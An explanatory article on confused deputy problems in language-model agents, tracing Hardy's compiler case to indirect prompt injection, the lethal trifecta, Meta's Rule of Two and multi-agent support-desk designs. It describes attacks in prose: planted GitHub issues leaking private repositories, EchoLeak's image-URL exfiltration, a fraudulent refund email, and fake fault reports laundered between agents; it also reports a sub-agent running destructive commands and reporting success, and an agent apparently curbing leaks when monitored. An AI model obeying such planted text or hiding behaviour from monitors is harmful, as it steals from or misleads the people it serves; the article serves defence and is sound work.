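# Confused deputy problems in language-model agents that read untrusted content

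## What a confused deputy is and how a language-model agent becomes one

A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority steers it into using that authority. In computer security, a *deputy* is any program that acts for others while holding authority of its own, such as a compiler on a shared machine or a payment service. The people, organisations and programs it acts for are its *principals*. A deputy becomes confused when it cannot determine which of its rights a request should draw on, or whose request it is carrying out, and so does something for an outsider that the outsider could not have done alone. This can happen without a stolen password, and even if the deputy's code has no bug in the ordinary sense.

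The term "confused deputy" dates from 1988 and comes from the study of operating systems. It has returned to wide use because of language-model agents, which are programs that let a language model call tools to do things such as read a mailbox, look up a customer or issue a refund. Many of these agents hold their owner's permissions while reading text that strangers wrote.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

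Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, was stored in a directory called SYSX. Users could give it the name of a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's engineers also made the compiler record statistics on which language features people used. It wrote these to a file called (SYSX)STAT, a name the engineers had written into the compiler itself. To let it write there, they gave the compiler "home files license", which lets a program write files in its own directory.

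The billing records were in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system found the compiler's licence and allowed the request. The debugging output overwrote the billing data, and Tymshare lost those records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The routine that writes debugging output worked exactly as intended. The compiler could refuse file names that point to another directory, but users have good reasons to send output there. It could refuse only names in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and a user with legitimate access to a file in SYSX might well ask for output there. Banning only (SYSX)BILL would leave the directory's other sensitive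 files exposed, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

The code was correct when the programmers wrote it, but became wrong when the engineers added the licence. To notice this, the engineers would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Changing the operating system's own rules also caused problems, because each new permission opened a hole in secure programs and each new restriction broke legitimate ones. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

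### Two sources of authority, and the capability

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the rights of the user who ran it, and its licence gave it additional rights over SYSX. The licence was meant for writing the statistics and the user's rights for writing the debugging output, but the compiler had no way to specify which of them a particular request relied on.

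In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro call this kind of authority *ambient*, meaning that a program exercises it without selecting it. They compare it to a world where doors have no keys and open for anyone entitled to pass. Under Unix file permissions, for example, a program that asks to open a file presents no particular credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the rights the program has.

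Tymshare's engineers first added a "switch hats" system call (a program's request to the operating system) that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could then ask to open (SYSX)BILL on the authority of the user who had invoked it, and the request would fail, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, the system had other kinds of rights besides access to files, and the changes were not confined to one place.

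The solution that convinced Hardy was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. The compiler holds a capability to the statistics file from the start, and a user who wants debugging output gives it a capability to the file that should receive that output. The compiler uses the first capability to write statistics and the second to write debugging output, so it needs no textual file names. A user without a capability to the billing file cannot direct debugging output there by typing the file's name.

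Miller and colleagues distinguish two properties that help prevent this problem. The first is the absence of ambient authority, which forces a program to choose which capability to use, so its programmers can tie each one to a purpose. This helps but guarantees little, since a careless program can still try every capability it holds until one works. The second, stronger property is that *designation*, the act of naming a thing, is never separated from the right to use it. When one party names the target, another supplies the right and a program combines the two, the first party has in effect borrowed the second's authority. Capabilities do stop the attack at Tymshare, but Rajani, Garg and Rezk showed formally in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that they do not stop every confused deputy attack.

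Retellings of Hardy's story tend to leave out that the compiler had no reason to use the billing file. It could write there only because its licence covered a whole directory, when the job needed one file. Miller and colleagues, in a version they admit is simplified, instead give the compiler access to the billing file so that it can do billing. An agent that runs on its owner's full set of logins is in a similar position to Hardy's compiler.

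### How outside text reaches the controls of an agent

Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model only produces text, but some of that text is a structured request, such as one to search the mailbox. Ordinary software around the model, often called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text so far. The model continues from there, and the loop runs until the task is done.

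Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one turn of the loop as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p,\ \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1},\ M_t)$$

where $f$ is the model, $a_t$ the action it produces at step $t$, $p$ the user's prompt, $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ the record of earlier actions and their results, and $M_t$ whatever memory persists from earlier sessions. Everything to the right of the bar can influence the next action. If the agent opens a stranger's letter at step three, the letter belongs to $\mathrm{Tr}$ from then on, and the formula has no separate slot for text that may inform the agent but may not direct it.

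The slot is missing from the model itself, not only from the notation. A model takes in text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. The operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the body of a retrieved web page all arrive in one such sequence. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older weakness, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into, say, a field on a web page, and the database executes it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate so that the database engine never interprets it as a command. A language model has no such separation because it predicts the next token from all the tokens before it, and David C doubts that anyone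 will ever fully fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

Developers try to supply a boundary by enclosing each stretch of text in tags that mark its role (system, user, tool output) and training models to give some roles more weight than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models internally represent text according to these tags. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained simple classifiers, called role probes, to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening after relabelling all of it as user text. Passages written in the style of the model's private reasoning still scored 85 per cent on average as reasoning,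 and close to zero as user text.

How a passage sounded outweighed its label. This also mattered for behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the probes found the least confusion about roles to 70 per cent where they found the most. Plain planted commands mostly failed against the models Ye and colleagues tested, so training does help. On their account, though, it teaches models to recognise familiar attacks, and a boundary would have to hold against unfamiliar ones.

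*Indirect prompt injection* exploits this weakness by planting instructions in content that an agent reads while working for someone else. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it for interview. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on deployed products. They found that text on a web page, invisible to the human reader, could steer the Bing chat assistant that had the page open. They compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, because whoever wrote the text can program the system that processes it.

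An agent can also take in an attacker's text that the user never asked it to read. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in the titles and descriptions that assistants fetch automatically to preview a link. In 480 runs in which the user asked only for a summary of a page, the agent sent private data to the attacker about 89 per cent of the time. The set-up favoured the attacker because the model was small, the secrets were in plain view and the page's text was not cleaned, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often a well-defended product would fail. The test does show that the attack can work when the user does nothing more than ask for a summary.

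Outside text can contain instructions without being an attack. A user who asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website wants it to obey the line about baking at 350°F. Siu and colleagues therefore call something indirect prompt injection only when an instruction from an unauthenticated source caused the action and the action does not serve the user's task. An email that makes a summarising agent send off the customer list meets both conditions.

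### The compiler's story retold for an agent

Most of the parts of Hardy's story have a counterpart in an agent that reads outside text.

| Part | Hardy's compiler | An agent that reads outside text |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The compiler | The agent |
| Authority of its own | Licence to write in SYSX | Its owner's logins, keys and tools |
| Who sets the deputy to work | A user of the machine | A user with an honest request |
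| Who names the target | The same user | Whoever wrote the page or mail |
| Target | (SYSX)BILL | An account, address or permission the outsider wants |
| Check that passes | The operating system finds the licence | The service finds a valid login |

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) examines this problem in agents that operate a web browser where the user is already signed in. The signed-in session supplies the authority and the page supplies the designation, the split that Miller and colleagues warn about. Such agents also defeat a standard web defence against forged requests, in which a site checks that each request is bound to the site's own genuine form. The agent loads and submits the genuine form, so the check cannot distinguish the agent's request from the user's.

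*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies a different phrase of Hardy's, that the compiler "serves two masters", to agents that write software. One master is the person who installed the agent, and the other is whatever document or tool description the agent last retrieved. The phrase fits less well because each of Hardy's two masters brought its own authority. A web page supplies only a request and a target, and all the authority comes from the agent's owner.

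The match is loose for the same reason. The compiler was confused about whose authority it was using, while the agent is confused about whose wishes it is serving. Lan and colleagues similarly write that the doubt in the classical case is about which principal the deputy serves, and in the agent's case about what the principal intended.

This difference affects which remedies work. Hardy's "switch hats" call lets a program specify whose authority it is using for an action. If the compiler had used its user's authority, the bad request would have failed, because the user had no right to the billing file. But if an agent used its user's authority for every action, a bad request to send mail or move money would still succeed, because the user has the right to do these things, even though they never wanted to. Capabilities have a similar problem. If an agent holds a capability to pay any account,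 outside text can still influence which account it pays.

David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He thinks designers can mitigate the classical kind of confused deputy, but with a model they can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does. On present evidence, this seems right about the model's internals. His claim doesn't settle how much ordinary software outside the model can guarantee, and his own advice relies on such software.

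### Two uses of the term

Writers on agents now use "confused deputy" in two senses, so someone reading several papers can easily mistake a remedy for one problem for a remedy for the other.

In the narrower sense, the attacker is the agent's own user. Siu and colleagues use the term only when a logged-in user obtains through the agent something that user has no permission to access. In their example, an employee who is not allowed to open the personnel database asks for everyone's salaries, and the agent, which is allowed to open it, answers. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a similar formal definition, and Hardy's compiler meets each condition in it. A privilege is a pair $(o, r)$, an object and a right over it. A confused deputy occurs when a user $U$ lacks $(o, r)$, a deputy $D$ has it, $U$ sends $D$ a request, and $D$ exercises $(o, r)$ as a result.

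Quarkslab, a security firm, built a small medical assistant to demonstrate this kind of failure. A user logged in as patient 1 asked for another patient's history, and the agent's lookup tool returned it. When the developers told the model to show patients only their own records, the direct request failed, but a note planted on a web page still got the agent to leak the data. A few lines of code in the lookup tool fixed the problem by comparing the requested patient number with the logged-in patient's number.

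In the broader sense, the attacker is a third party whose text the agent reads, and the user is a bystander or the victim. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines the confused deputy as an agent that has legitimate authority but is steered by injected content toward an attacker's goal. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, uses the term the same way, for cases where the adversary "controls content, not code". Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe prompt injection as a variant of the problem in which untrusted content gains the authority of the human at the top of the chain.

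Siu and colleagues would classify these cases as indirect prompt injection, and their stricter terminology matters in practice. Quarkslab's fix works because the logged-in user has no right to the record. When a stranger's text steers an agent working for a user who does have that right, the same check passes and the harm still occurs.

Still, the two senses are closer than the dispute over words suggests. The definition in *Proof-of-Continuity* also covers the broader case if the stranger counts as $U$ and the planted text as the request. The difference is that the deputy's software has no login for this $U$, so it can't look up $U$'s rights. What follows is mainly about the broader case, and "confused deputy" has the broader sense from here on.

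### A support desk with three agents

An online shop's support desk might consist of three agents. The mail reader can only read customers' mail and report what it contains. The *orchestrator* assigns work to the other agents and decides the next step from their reports. The account agent can read customer records, send mail and issue refunds.

The division looks prudent. David C recommends that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's, a rule that came out of an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The mail reader satisfies the rule. Data theft is also easy when one agent opens strangers' mail, holds customer data and has a way to send it out, and no agent here does all three.

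Now an attacker sends a mail that quotes a real order number, complains that the kettle came cracked and asks for a refund. The attacker claims that the old bank account is closed and asks for the money to go to a new one. The mail reader reports a damaged kettle and a customer who wants a refund to the new account. The orchestrator, whose task is to settle complaints, tells the account agent to refund the order to that account, and the account agent does so. The right to issue refunds corresponds to the compiler's licence, and the new account number corresponds to (SYSX)BILL.

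This message does not look like an attack on a language model. It contains no command to disregard earlier instructions, and an honest customer who had changed banks might send the same words. The shop also cannot have its agents ignore customers' requests, because a support desk exists to act on them. The message may properly start a refund, but it should not by itself determine where the money goes.

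The framework of Siu and colleagues handles this kind of detail inconsistently. They discuss a shopping agent that finds, inside a recipe, an instruction to use a particular payment method, and they count obeying it as a violation even though the purchase serves the user's task. Their formal condition, however, excuses an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task, so it would allow both the payment instruction and the thief's account number. Their verdict on the example is better than the formal condition, because an action can serve the task as a whole while one of its arguments comes from someone with no authority to choose it.

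Splitting the desk into three agents has also made the path from the stranger's words to the refund less direct. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related failure, in which an agent without a permission asks an agent that has it, and the second agent accepts the request as legitimate. The paper attributes this failure to models' trust in whatever arrives from upstream. Mellafe Zuvic likewise lists handoffs between agents among the channels through which an adversary's content can arrive.

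Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping one record of who passed authority to whom and a separate record of each piece of content's *provenance*, meaning where it came from and where it can flow. At the support desk, the record of authority is correct. The shop authorised the orchestrator, the orchestrator sent the task, and a digital signature could prove that it did. But even if the account agent checked that signature on every message, it would have no way to learn that the account number came from a stranger's email.

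## Finding the combinations of access that make one agent dangerous

A builder can learn a lot about an agent's exposure by listing what it can read and do, before testing any model. For each agent at the support desk, the list should include the places where an outsider can put text that the agent will read, the private data the agent can access, the routes by which data can leave, and what the agent can change, such as refunds, files and permissions.

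### Taking the inventory of one agent

The lists should cover everything the agent has permission to do, not just what its task requires. An agent with the login to a mailbox can access every message in it, even if its instructions mention only today's complaints.

A source counts as untrusted if an outsider could write to it, even if outsiders rarely do. Mail, web pages and support tickets clearly qualify. A shared folder also qualifies if a supplier can upload files to it, as does the preview text an assistant fetches for a link.

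Other sources of untrusted content are easier to miss because they look like parts of the agent. A tool's description, which the model reads to learn what the tool does, comes from whoever supplies the tool. Microsoft (2025) warns that a tool can change after a user has approved it, and that the new version may steal or manipulate data. The builder therefore has to repeat the inventory when the supplier changes the tool.

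Installed skills raise the same difficulty. A skill is a package of instructions, code and other files that equips an agent for a type of task, and public marketplaces distribute them. In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 11 open-source agents and confirmed 104 vulnerabilities through which a skill's author could control a sensitive operation, such as running a command or reading a file. Only 33 of the 104 still worked when the researchers delivered the same text as an ordinary prompt, which suggests that many of the attacks depend on how these agents load skills. The researchers wrote the hostile skills themselves, but they also ran 633 real skills from public marketplaces, and about a quarter of those tests (743 of 2,963) followed the same vulnerable paths in the agents' code.

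Stored memory is an untrusted source if any session that writes to it also reads outside text. If an agent summarises a stranger's web page into its notes on Monday, it will read the stranger's words, or a paraphrase of them, when it reads those notes on Tuesday, even if it has no web page open.

The list of private data should include whatever is already in the model's context, as well as the databases and folders the agent can open. *EchoLeak*, a page by the security firm Aim Labs about a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, reports that the assistant could have leaked the whole chat history, the documents it had fetched, and details such as the user's name that Microsoft's software had loaded in advance. The list should also include any passwords and keys in the agent's standing instructions.

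Exits are the hardest to list completely. Sending mail and calling an outside service are obvious, but a web address can also carry data. When a program requests the address, any text after the server's name reaches whoever runs that server and appears in their logs. If an agent's answer contains an image at such an address, the program that displays the answer requests the image, and the data leaves without anyone clicking. With a link, the data leaves only if someone clicks. Even an unsent draft can be an exit if the mail program loads its images, an outsider can read its folder, or a busy colleague sends it.

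A single tool can appear on several lists. An email tool brings in text from strangers, reads private messages and can send new ones. A tool that fetches web pages brings in text and can send data out in the URLs it requests.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives builders a short test to apply to these lists. An agent has the *lethal trifecta* if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can use an agent with all three to steal the private data.

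The test works because this kind of theft needs every part. With $U$ for untrusted content, $P$ for private data and $E$ for an exit,

$$\text{theft by planted text} \;\Rightarrow\; U \wedge P \wedge E$$

so an agent that lacks any one of the three cannot commit this theft. Without untrusted content, the attacker has no way to instruct the agent. Without private data, an agent under the attacker's full control has nothing worth sending. Without an exit, the agent may collect the data and do as the attacker wishes with it, but the attacker never receives it. The implication doesn't run the other way. An agent with all three parts may resist a particular attack, perhaps because its model recognises the trick, but its owner is then relying on the model to recognise the next one too.

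Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such a leak, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. That route is probably the easiest part of the trifecta to give up, since an email assistant has to read email and people want it to know their affairs. But a vendor can block it only in its own product. Users who connect tools from several suppliers can assemble the trifecta themselves, and no single vendor can then prevent the leak.

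Removing one part of a dangerous combination only works if the removal is complete, so a filter that misses some attacks is not enough. Willison is scornful of filters that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

### The GitHub MCP server

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools through it. GitHub, a site where developers keep code in project folders called repositories, supplies an MCP server that lets an agent read and change a user's repositories. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) documents how an outsider could use this server to reach private repositories.

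The researchers set up a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers filed one containing planted instructions. The account's owner then asked an agent running on Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read that issue, fetched data from the private repositories, and put it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository, where anybody could read it. The leaked data included the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America, and a salary.

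The GitHub issue contained the untrusted content, the private repositories held the private data, and the pull request sent that data out. Willison points out that a single MCP server provided access to all three. Because none of the server's tools was malicious or faulty, Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by changing its server alone.

Invariant Labs' remedy is a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. Software outside the model compares each call with the earlier ones and blocks any call that names a different repository. An agent that starts a session by reading strangers' issues on a public repository therefore cannot access the private ones in that session. The rule would not help if the agent could also open the owner's mailbox, for example, through another server.

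GitHub made several changes over the following months. In August GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories and blocking those that contain secrets such as access keys. GitHub acknowledges that this won't stop leaks of other data, so much of what leaked in the demonstration, such as a salary, would presumably still get through. In December GitHub (2025) started removing hidden text, such as invisible characters, from issues and pull requests by default, but this doesn't remove visible instructions. The same release added an optional "Lockdown mode", which withholds issues and comments on public repositories unless their author has permission to change the code. In January GitHub (2026) began automatically filtering tools by the permissions of the user's access token, the credential that the agent presents.

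Lockdown mode comes closest to removing a part of the trifecta, because it keeps most strangers' text away from the agent. A token that covers only the public repository would instead remove access to private data. The user has to choose these protections, and a default installation with a broad token still has all three parts.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for Microsoft's office programs, answers an employee's questions using the mail and files that employee can read. In January 2025, Aim Labs reported to Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot leak this data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from what Aim Labs published.

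The attacker needed no account and sent only text in an email. Later, the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with other material. Instructions in the email led Copilot to put private data into the address of an image in its answer. When the employee's program displayed the answer, it loaded the image, which sent the data to the attacker.

Microsoft had safeguards at several points on this path. A classifier looked for planted instructions, but the email was worded as a business request to its human recipient, so it passed. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but recognised only one of the two common ways to write them. The browser loaded images only from approved servers, but one of them belonged to a Microsoft Teams preview service that would fetch any address it received. The browser therefore allowed the request, and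 the preview service sent the data outside Microsoft.

EchoLeak combined an outsider's email, the employee's mail and files, and an image load. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) counts it as another instance of the trifecta. The case also shows why an inventory of an agent's access should cover more than its tools. Copilot could not send email on its own, so someone who listed only its tools might have found no way for data to leave. The data could leave through the chat window that displayed Copilot's answers, which could load images from a list of approved servers presumably written for other reasons.

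Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, before the flaw became public on 11 June, and confirmed that no customers had been affected. Reddy and Gujral report second-hand that Microsoft now strips embedded images and the overlooked style of link from external mail. Aim Labs mention that customers can also configure Copilot to ignore external email. That setting removes the untrusted mail, but Copilot then cannot use anything that their own customers and suppliers have emailed. Microsoft (2025) lists "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods" among its general defences. This is useful, but the Teams route was not a known method until Aim Labs found it.

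### Silent Egress

These cases show that the attack is possible, but not how often it succeeds. The *Silent Egress* experiment of February 2026 measured this, though its set-up favoured the attacker. Lan and colleagues tested one model, qwen2.5:7b, on their own machine. They planted instructions in four places on a web page (the title, the description, the body and the text of links) and led the agent there either directly or through redirects. They told it to send the secret either in one request or in four fragments. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

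Summed across the separate combinations, a request reached the attacker's server in 238 of 240 runs when the agent was to send the secret in one request and in 185 of 240 when it had to split the secret across several, for a total of 423 of 480 (88.1 per cent). Splitting made the attack somewhat less reliable but made each request look less suspicious. In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted that server.

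In 95 per cent of the successful attacks, the agent's written answer gave no sign of the theft, so the place to look for it is the network traffic.

The researchers then tested defences, alone and in combination, against one version of the attack that had always succeeded, running each setup 30 times.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which data reached the attacker |
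|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to ignore commands in web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking the page as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both of these | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| List of approved destinations | 100% | 0% |

The last row illustrates the logic of the trifecta. The planted text steered the agent every time, but the theft always failed because outbound access was blocked. Filters that inspected outgoing data also reduced leaks to zero, but with them in place the agent made few or no attempts to leak anything. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids suspicious data when monitoring is active. It's hard to see how the model would have known about the monitoring, so the filter results deserve less weight.

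The test of approved destinations was also easy, since the attacker's server was not on the list. Lan and colleagues warn that attackers can route data through a trusted site that forwards requests, as happened in EchoLeak. The experiment supports using software to restrict where an agent can send data, rather than relying on instructions to the model, but it doesn't show how often the restrictions in real systems are as tight as the one in the test.

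### Harm that needs no theft

The trifecta is a test for data theft, but an agent that passes it can still do serious damage, because some attacks don't require the attacker to learn anything. Suppose the shop had one agent that read customers' mail and issued refunds, but couldn't access customer records or send data out. It would pass the test because it couldn't leak the private details in customers' mail. The thief's email about the cracked kettle could still make it issue a refund to the thief's account. Planted text could also make a similar agent delete an order or change a password.

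Willison (2025) acknowledges in *Prompt injection*, his series of posts on the subject, that the trifecta covers only the theft of data and that agents with access to tools pose "even nastier risks."

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the test to such cases. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

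- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

A session here means a stretch of work within one context window, which is the text available to the model. A person or some other reliable check should supervise any agent that needs all three properties within one session. The rule broadens two parts of the trifecta, so that B includes sensitive systems as well as private data, and C includes changing things as well as sending data out.

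Meta illustrates the choices with an assistant that handles someone's email. The owner could let it read mail only from trusted senders, which leaves B and C, or run it in a test environment with no sensitive data, which leaves A and C. In the third design, the assistant could read everything but would either write only to trusted recipients or need a person's approval before sending a draft. Meta counts this design as A and B. All three designs block the theft but produce very different assistants.

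### Pairs that can still do harm

Meta's original diagram labelled every overlap of two properties "safe". Willison praised the rule but soon objected that untrusted input (A) combined with the power to change things (C) can do harm even without access to private systems or data (B). Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system. On that reading, an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to its user's security, as in a sealed test environment. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk" in the diagram.

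The reply preserves the rule but changes how a builder must apply it. If every system that matters falls under B, an agent that can change such a system already has both B and C, and reading outside text gives it all three. For harm by action, the rule therefore comes down to whether the agent both reads outside text and can change something that matters. A builder who files the refund tool under C, but leaves B blank because the agent cannot open customer records, will approve the agent that pays the thief.

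An agent with A and B can mislead people even if it changes nothing. Planted text may lead it to tell the shop's manager that a supplier has new bank details, and the manager may then pay the wrong account. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's answers among the lower-consequence outcomes that the rule doesn't address, but this mistake could be expensive. Memory is also a problem because the rule applies to one session at a time. If an agent with A and B saves notes, a later session with B and C may read them and act on a stranger's words without having opened anything from outside. A careful builder would treat saving the notes as a change of state, or treat the notes as untrustworthy input to the later session.

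The safety of an agent with B and C depends on keeping untrusted text out. A filter that checks only who sent or posted the text isn't enough, because a trusted colleague can forward a stranger's email, and a developer authorized to edit a repository can paste a stranger's bug report into it. Such an agent can also do damage with no attacker involved, and Meta says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

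The rule is still useful, because it catches more than the trifecta does and a builder can apply it without knowing anything about the model. But the result depends on how honestly the builder decides what counts as sensitive or untrusted.

### Whether useful agents need all three

The obvious objection is that an agent with only two of the properties is often not useful enough to deploy. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, observes that companies' existing agents often have the complete trifecta. GitHub lists workflows that should run with lockdown switched off, such as sorting new issues and detecting spam, because their purpose is to read what strangers write. Meta concedes that some sought-after uses will be hard to fit into its rule, such as background work where stopping for human approval is disruptive or ineffective.

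A task may need strangers' text, private data and a way to send data out, but often not all at the same moment, so a builder can often split the work into sessions that keep them apart. For example, one session could read public bug reports and record which part of the program each concerns, and a fresh session could then open the private code. The first session must pass on only something narrow, such as a choice from a fixed list, because a free-text summary can carry a stranger's instructions into the second.

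Another defense is to remove access as the work proceeds. Meta describes an agent that searches the web without access to anything sensitive, then makes a one-way switch to internal systems and loses its ability to communicate externally. The switch must be one-way because text from the web remains in the model's context, so restoring communication later in the session would make data theft possible again. Even without external communication, an agent that can write to internal systems could damage them by following instructions in that text. Microsoft similarly recommends short-lived privileges that the system removes after each use. This shortens the time in which an attack can succeed, but an agent that has read a hostile page is just as exposed when it regains the privilege, unless it has started with a fresh context in between.

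When neither of these fits, the remaining option is to ask a person for approval before the risky step. In the GitHub demonstration, the program running the agent asked users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs note that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. EchoLeak involved no tool call to confirm, because the leak happened while the program displayed an answer.

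These measures can keep many useful agents from leaking data, but they protect the support-desk agent less because it has to act on complaints from strangers.

### The support desk's inventory

None of the shop's three agents has all three parts of the trifecta, provided the shop is careful with some details. The mail reader handles private data as well as untrusted content, since customers put addresses and personal troubles in their letters. It must therefore have no way to send data outside the shop, and the shop should check that no program loads images from its reports. The account agent reads customer records, which can include text the customer typed, such as a delivery note. That text would give the agent all three parts, so the shop limits its lookup tool to order numbers, dates, amounts and payment references.

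The orchestrator's row shows no dangerous combination of access only because the inventory classifies the mail reader's reports as the shop's own text. The orchestrator receives the thief's account number in one of those reports.

| Agent | Untrusted content it reads directly | Private data it can read | Ways data can leave | What it can change | Parts of the trifecta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail reader | Customers' mail | Personal details in that mail | None; it reports only to the orchestrator | Nothing | Two |
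| Orchestrator | None; it reads the other agents' reports | No store of its own | None; it writes only to the other agents | Nothing directly; it assigns work | None |
| Account agent | None; it reads the orchestrator's tasks and fixed fields from records | Orders and payment references | Mail to customers | Refunds | Two |

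## Tracing contaminated text from one agent to the next

Anyone can get text to the support desk's orchestrator by sending the shop a letter, but an inventory that examines each agent separately won't show this. The builder also has to trace text from agent to agent to see what it can reach.

### Why an honest agent's report can carry an attack

A builder might defend the orchestrator's trust in the mail reader like this:

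1. The orchestrator knows that the report came from the mail reader.
2. The mail reader is honest: it reports what it reads and does not try to mislead anyone.
3. A report from an agent known to be honest is safe to act on.
4. Therefore, the orchestrator can safely act on the report.

The argument fails because an honest reporter can still pass on an unsafe report. The mail reader's honesty is a good reason to believe that a letter arrived and that it asked for a refund to a new account. But the mail reader did not write the letter, so its honesty is no reason to believe that the letter's author placed the order or owns the account.

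Let $W$ be the event that a letter contains a certain request, $R$ the event that the mail reader reports it, and $L$ the event that the request is legitimate. If the mail reader reports every request it finds and invents none, then $R$ happens exactly when $W$ does, and

$$P(L \mid R) = P(L \mid W)$$

so the orchestrator should trust the request exactly as much as if it had opened the letter itself. A mail reader that held back suspicious letters would make its reports somewhat better evidence. How much better would depend on its skill at spotting fraud, which is a different thing from honesty.

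*What Guides the Agent?* (2026) assumes an agent that is "honest but vulnerable", meaning that it does not try to harm its user but may mistake planted text for instructions. The thief at the support desk can succeed without that mistake, because the mail reader can understand the letter correctly, report it accurately and still pass the thief's account number to the orchestrator.

A signature on a message is evidence only of who sent it. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a check that required a valid proof from an authorised signer before a tool would act. In a trial with one model, a false claim passed the check because a compromised signer had supplied a valid proof.

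In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) attacked a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. Attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31 per cent of the time, and 2.8 per cent of the time when every message carried a signature and a record of its origins. Signatures stop an outsider from forging a message, but in one of the attacks they count, a steered agent writes the attacker's instructions into its own output, which it would sign like any other. Their explanation, that injected instructions cannot forge signatures, doesn't cover this case. The record of origins may explain the reduction, but they did not test it separately.

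An agent's label can also name the wrong model. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which a user asked for help freeing disk space, using an installed skill whose script contained destructive commands. The orchestrator gave the whole job to a sub-agent that was labeled as a frontier model but was running a lower-tier one. The sub-agent ran the script and reported success, and the orchestrator accepted the report without having it verified. A single run can't show how often this happens, and the script would still have been harmful if the label had been correct.

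### Attacks on the coordination between agents

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) shows how far an attacker can get when every agent is benign. In its threat model, the attacker controls none of the agents and cannot write to the system directly, but does control a web page or file that the system will open while working for its user. For example, the user might ask for a summary of a forum where the attacker has posted.

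Triedman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of text that agents exchange. *Data* is the content an agent was asked to produce, such as the summary of a page. *Metadata* is the text that coordinates the work, such as status reports, error messages and notes on progress. An orchestrator uses metadata to decide which agent acts next, so an attacker who can forge it can influence that decision.

In one attack, a hostile page is written to look like a fault report and presents the attacker's action as the way around the fault. The agent that opened the page reports the problem, as it should. The orchestrator then looks for an agent that can apply the suggested remedy and asks it to do so. By then the request looks like the trusted output of a trusted agent, an effect that Triedman and colleagues call *laundering* and identify as a case of Hardy's confused deputy.

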